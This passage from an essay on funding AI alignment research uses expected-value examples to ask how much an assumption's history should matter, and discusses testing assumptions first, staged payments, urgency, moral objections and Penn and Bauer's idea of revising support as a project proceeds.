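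If the funder is 50% confident in the assumption, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $10 million. After subtracting the $5 million cost, the net value is $5 million, so she should fund the project. If she then learns that the assumption came from a single experiment that may have been misread, and her confidence falls to 20%, the expected benefit falls to $4 million and the net value to −$1 million, so she should refuse.

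She could also test the assumption first. Suppose a conclusive test costs $0.5 million and she funds the project only if the assumption holds. If it does, the project's net value is $20 million − $5 million = $15 million. At 50% confidence, testing first has a net value of 0.5 × $15 million − $0.5 million = $7 million. At 20% confidence, it is 0.2 × $15 million − $0.5 million = $2.5 million.

| Net value in millions of dollars | At 50% confidence | At 20% confidence |
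|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Fund without testing | 5 | −1 |
| Test, and fund only if the assumption holds | 7 | 2.5 |

Testing the assumption first is the best option whether or not the funder believes its history matters. With these numbers, testing beats untested funding whenever her confidence in the assumption is below 90%, and beats refusal whenever it is above about 3%. If she could only refuse or fund without a test, the history would reverse her decision. With testing available, two people who disagree strongly about what the history implies can still agree to run the test. Once the test has shown that the assumption holds, its history should have no further effect on the decision.

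It also takes a fairly damning history to reduce someone's confidence from 50% to 20%. The odds change from 1:1 to 1:4, so the funder must think such a history is four times as likely if the assumption is false as if it is true. If she thinks it is only twice as likely, her confidence should fall to 33%, and the untested project would still have a net value of about $1.7 million. Her decision should change only if her confidence falls below 25%. Learning that the main experiment was misleading might justify a drop that large, but learning that its author had unpleasant political views almost never would.

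A conclusive test would also be hard to devise. If the test gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the assumption was true, testing would still be the best option for both funders, with a net value of 6 for the more confident one and 1.8 for the less confident one. If it were wrong 30% of the time, those values would fall to 4 and 0.4. The more confident funder should then fund the project without testing, while the less confident one would have only a slight reason to test.

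### When there is no cheap test

Some assumptions about AI systems that do not exist yet are expensive to test. If a funder can't learn whether such an assumption holds until the project is finished, she has to choose between the first two rows of the table, and the idea's history may decide her choice. She should therefore examine that history especially carefully. If she refuses to fund the project because the history misled her, she will probably never find out that she was wrong.

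However, the early part of a project can often serve as a test. Suppose the first $2 million would show whether the assumption holds, and the funder could then withhold the other $3 million. The project would have a net value of $15 million if the assumption held and would lose $2 million if it did not. Its expected net value would be $6.5 million at 50% confidence and $1.4 million at 20%, so she should start the project in either case.

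The Alignment Project's payment rules make it easier to stop a project this way, because AISI normally pays monthly in arrears and only after receiving reports on agreed milestones. This works only if a milestone tests the doubtful assumption, rather than just showing that the team has hired its staff and written two papers. Payment in arrears is harder for a new group with no savings than for a large university, so it may favour established institutions. AISI says it may pay in advance in exceptional cases.

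Testing first may also take too long. Suppose the test takes a year, and the delay reduces the value of a useful result from $100 million to $70 million. The project is then worth only $9 million if the assumption holds. If the funder is 50% confident in the assumption, testing first has a net value of $4 million, compared with $5 million for starting at once, so she would do better not to wait. If she is 20% confident, testing first is still worth $1.3 million, so she should wait for the result.

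She could also start the project and the test together. If she had spent half the project's money by the time the result arrived, this option would be worth 5.75 at 50% confidence, more than starting without a test or waiting for one. At 20% confidence it would be worth only 0.5. Urgency is therefore a good reason to start immediately if she already finds the assumption plausible, but a poor reason to stop questioning the assumption if she doubts it.

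*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* takes the argument from urgency further. It argues that if AI transforms the world within a decade, conventional research will not solve in time the problems that would remain even if AI systems did what people intended, such as mass unemployment, misuse and the welfare of AI systems themselves. It concludes that pausing AI development would be the best response. In the example, the chance of success would then be close to zero instead of 20%, so neither the project nor the test would be worth funding. But the essay's argument is about solving these problems completely, and a project that only made mass unemployment less harmful could still be worth its cost.

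Testing the assumption does not answer a moral objection. Suppose the project would use private messages that a company collected without its users' consent. The objection would be just as strong if the assumption turned out to be true. The funder can ask whether the researchers could use other data. If using other data would add $1 million to the cost, the untested project would still have a net value of $4 million at 50% confidence, and she could fund it on the condition that the researchers use that data. If there were no other data, she would have to decide whether the objection rules out the project or whether a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

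Other moral objections are about effects. Gebru and Torres, for example, argue that the effort to build AGI harms marginalised people, and a funder can investigate that claim. If she finds that a project would contribute to such harm, she should count that against the project and consider whether the people harmed would also be the ones who benefit.

A funder should not present a moral objection as a factual one. If she finds a project's founders repugnant, she might lower her confidence in their assumption from 50% to 20%, although she has learned nothing about whether it is true. Her colleagues would then think that a test could settle the matter, and might pay for one whose result she would ignore. She should say that she objects to supporting these people, so that her colleagues can evaluate that objection directly.

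### Changing support as the work goes on

Funders can revise their decisions as a project proceeds. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, argue that a project is worth pursuing if it responds well to developments around it. These include new experiments and observations, models that other researchers are developing, and changes in how people use the results. Penn and Bauer want funders to adjust support continually, in what they call "dynamic trajectories of support".

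Penn and Bauer compare Ptolemaic astronomy with modern pseudoscience that also puts the earth at the centre of the universe. The two share a central idea and an ancestry, so a funder who looked only at origins would have trouble telling them apart. Penn and Bauer instead judge a project by how it responds to observations. Each year, a funder has more evidence of how a project responds but learns nothing new from its origin, so the origin should gradually matter less.

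This approach also helps funders judge a team separately from its tools. The DeepMind team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, tested them against a simpler method, and changed direction when the autoencoders did badly. A funder following Penn and Bauer could have reduced support for the tool while thinking better of the team, whereas one who judged the team only by the success of its earlier programme might have cut support for both.

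A team that changes its goal after every disappointment, however, can look very responsive and never finish anything. The funder could guard against this by asking the team, before work begins, which results would and would not make it change course. She would also need to be patient with slow projects, since a team may have no results to respond to for the first year.

Penn and Bauer think the best judges would be people who understand both a project's science and the history and philosophy of science, so they recommend placing philosophers inside research projects. A philosopher who works with a team every day would notice assumptions that a grant panel misses, but might also come to share them. Penn and Bauer therefore want these philosophers to remain active among other philosophers, who would continue to assess their philosophical work. Such an arrangement could cost more than the research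 funded by one of the Alignment Project's £50,000 grants, but would cost very little compared with a grant the size of Resolution's.
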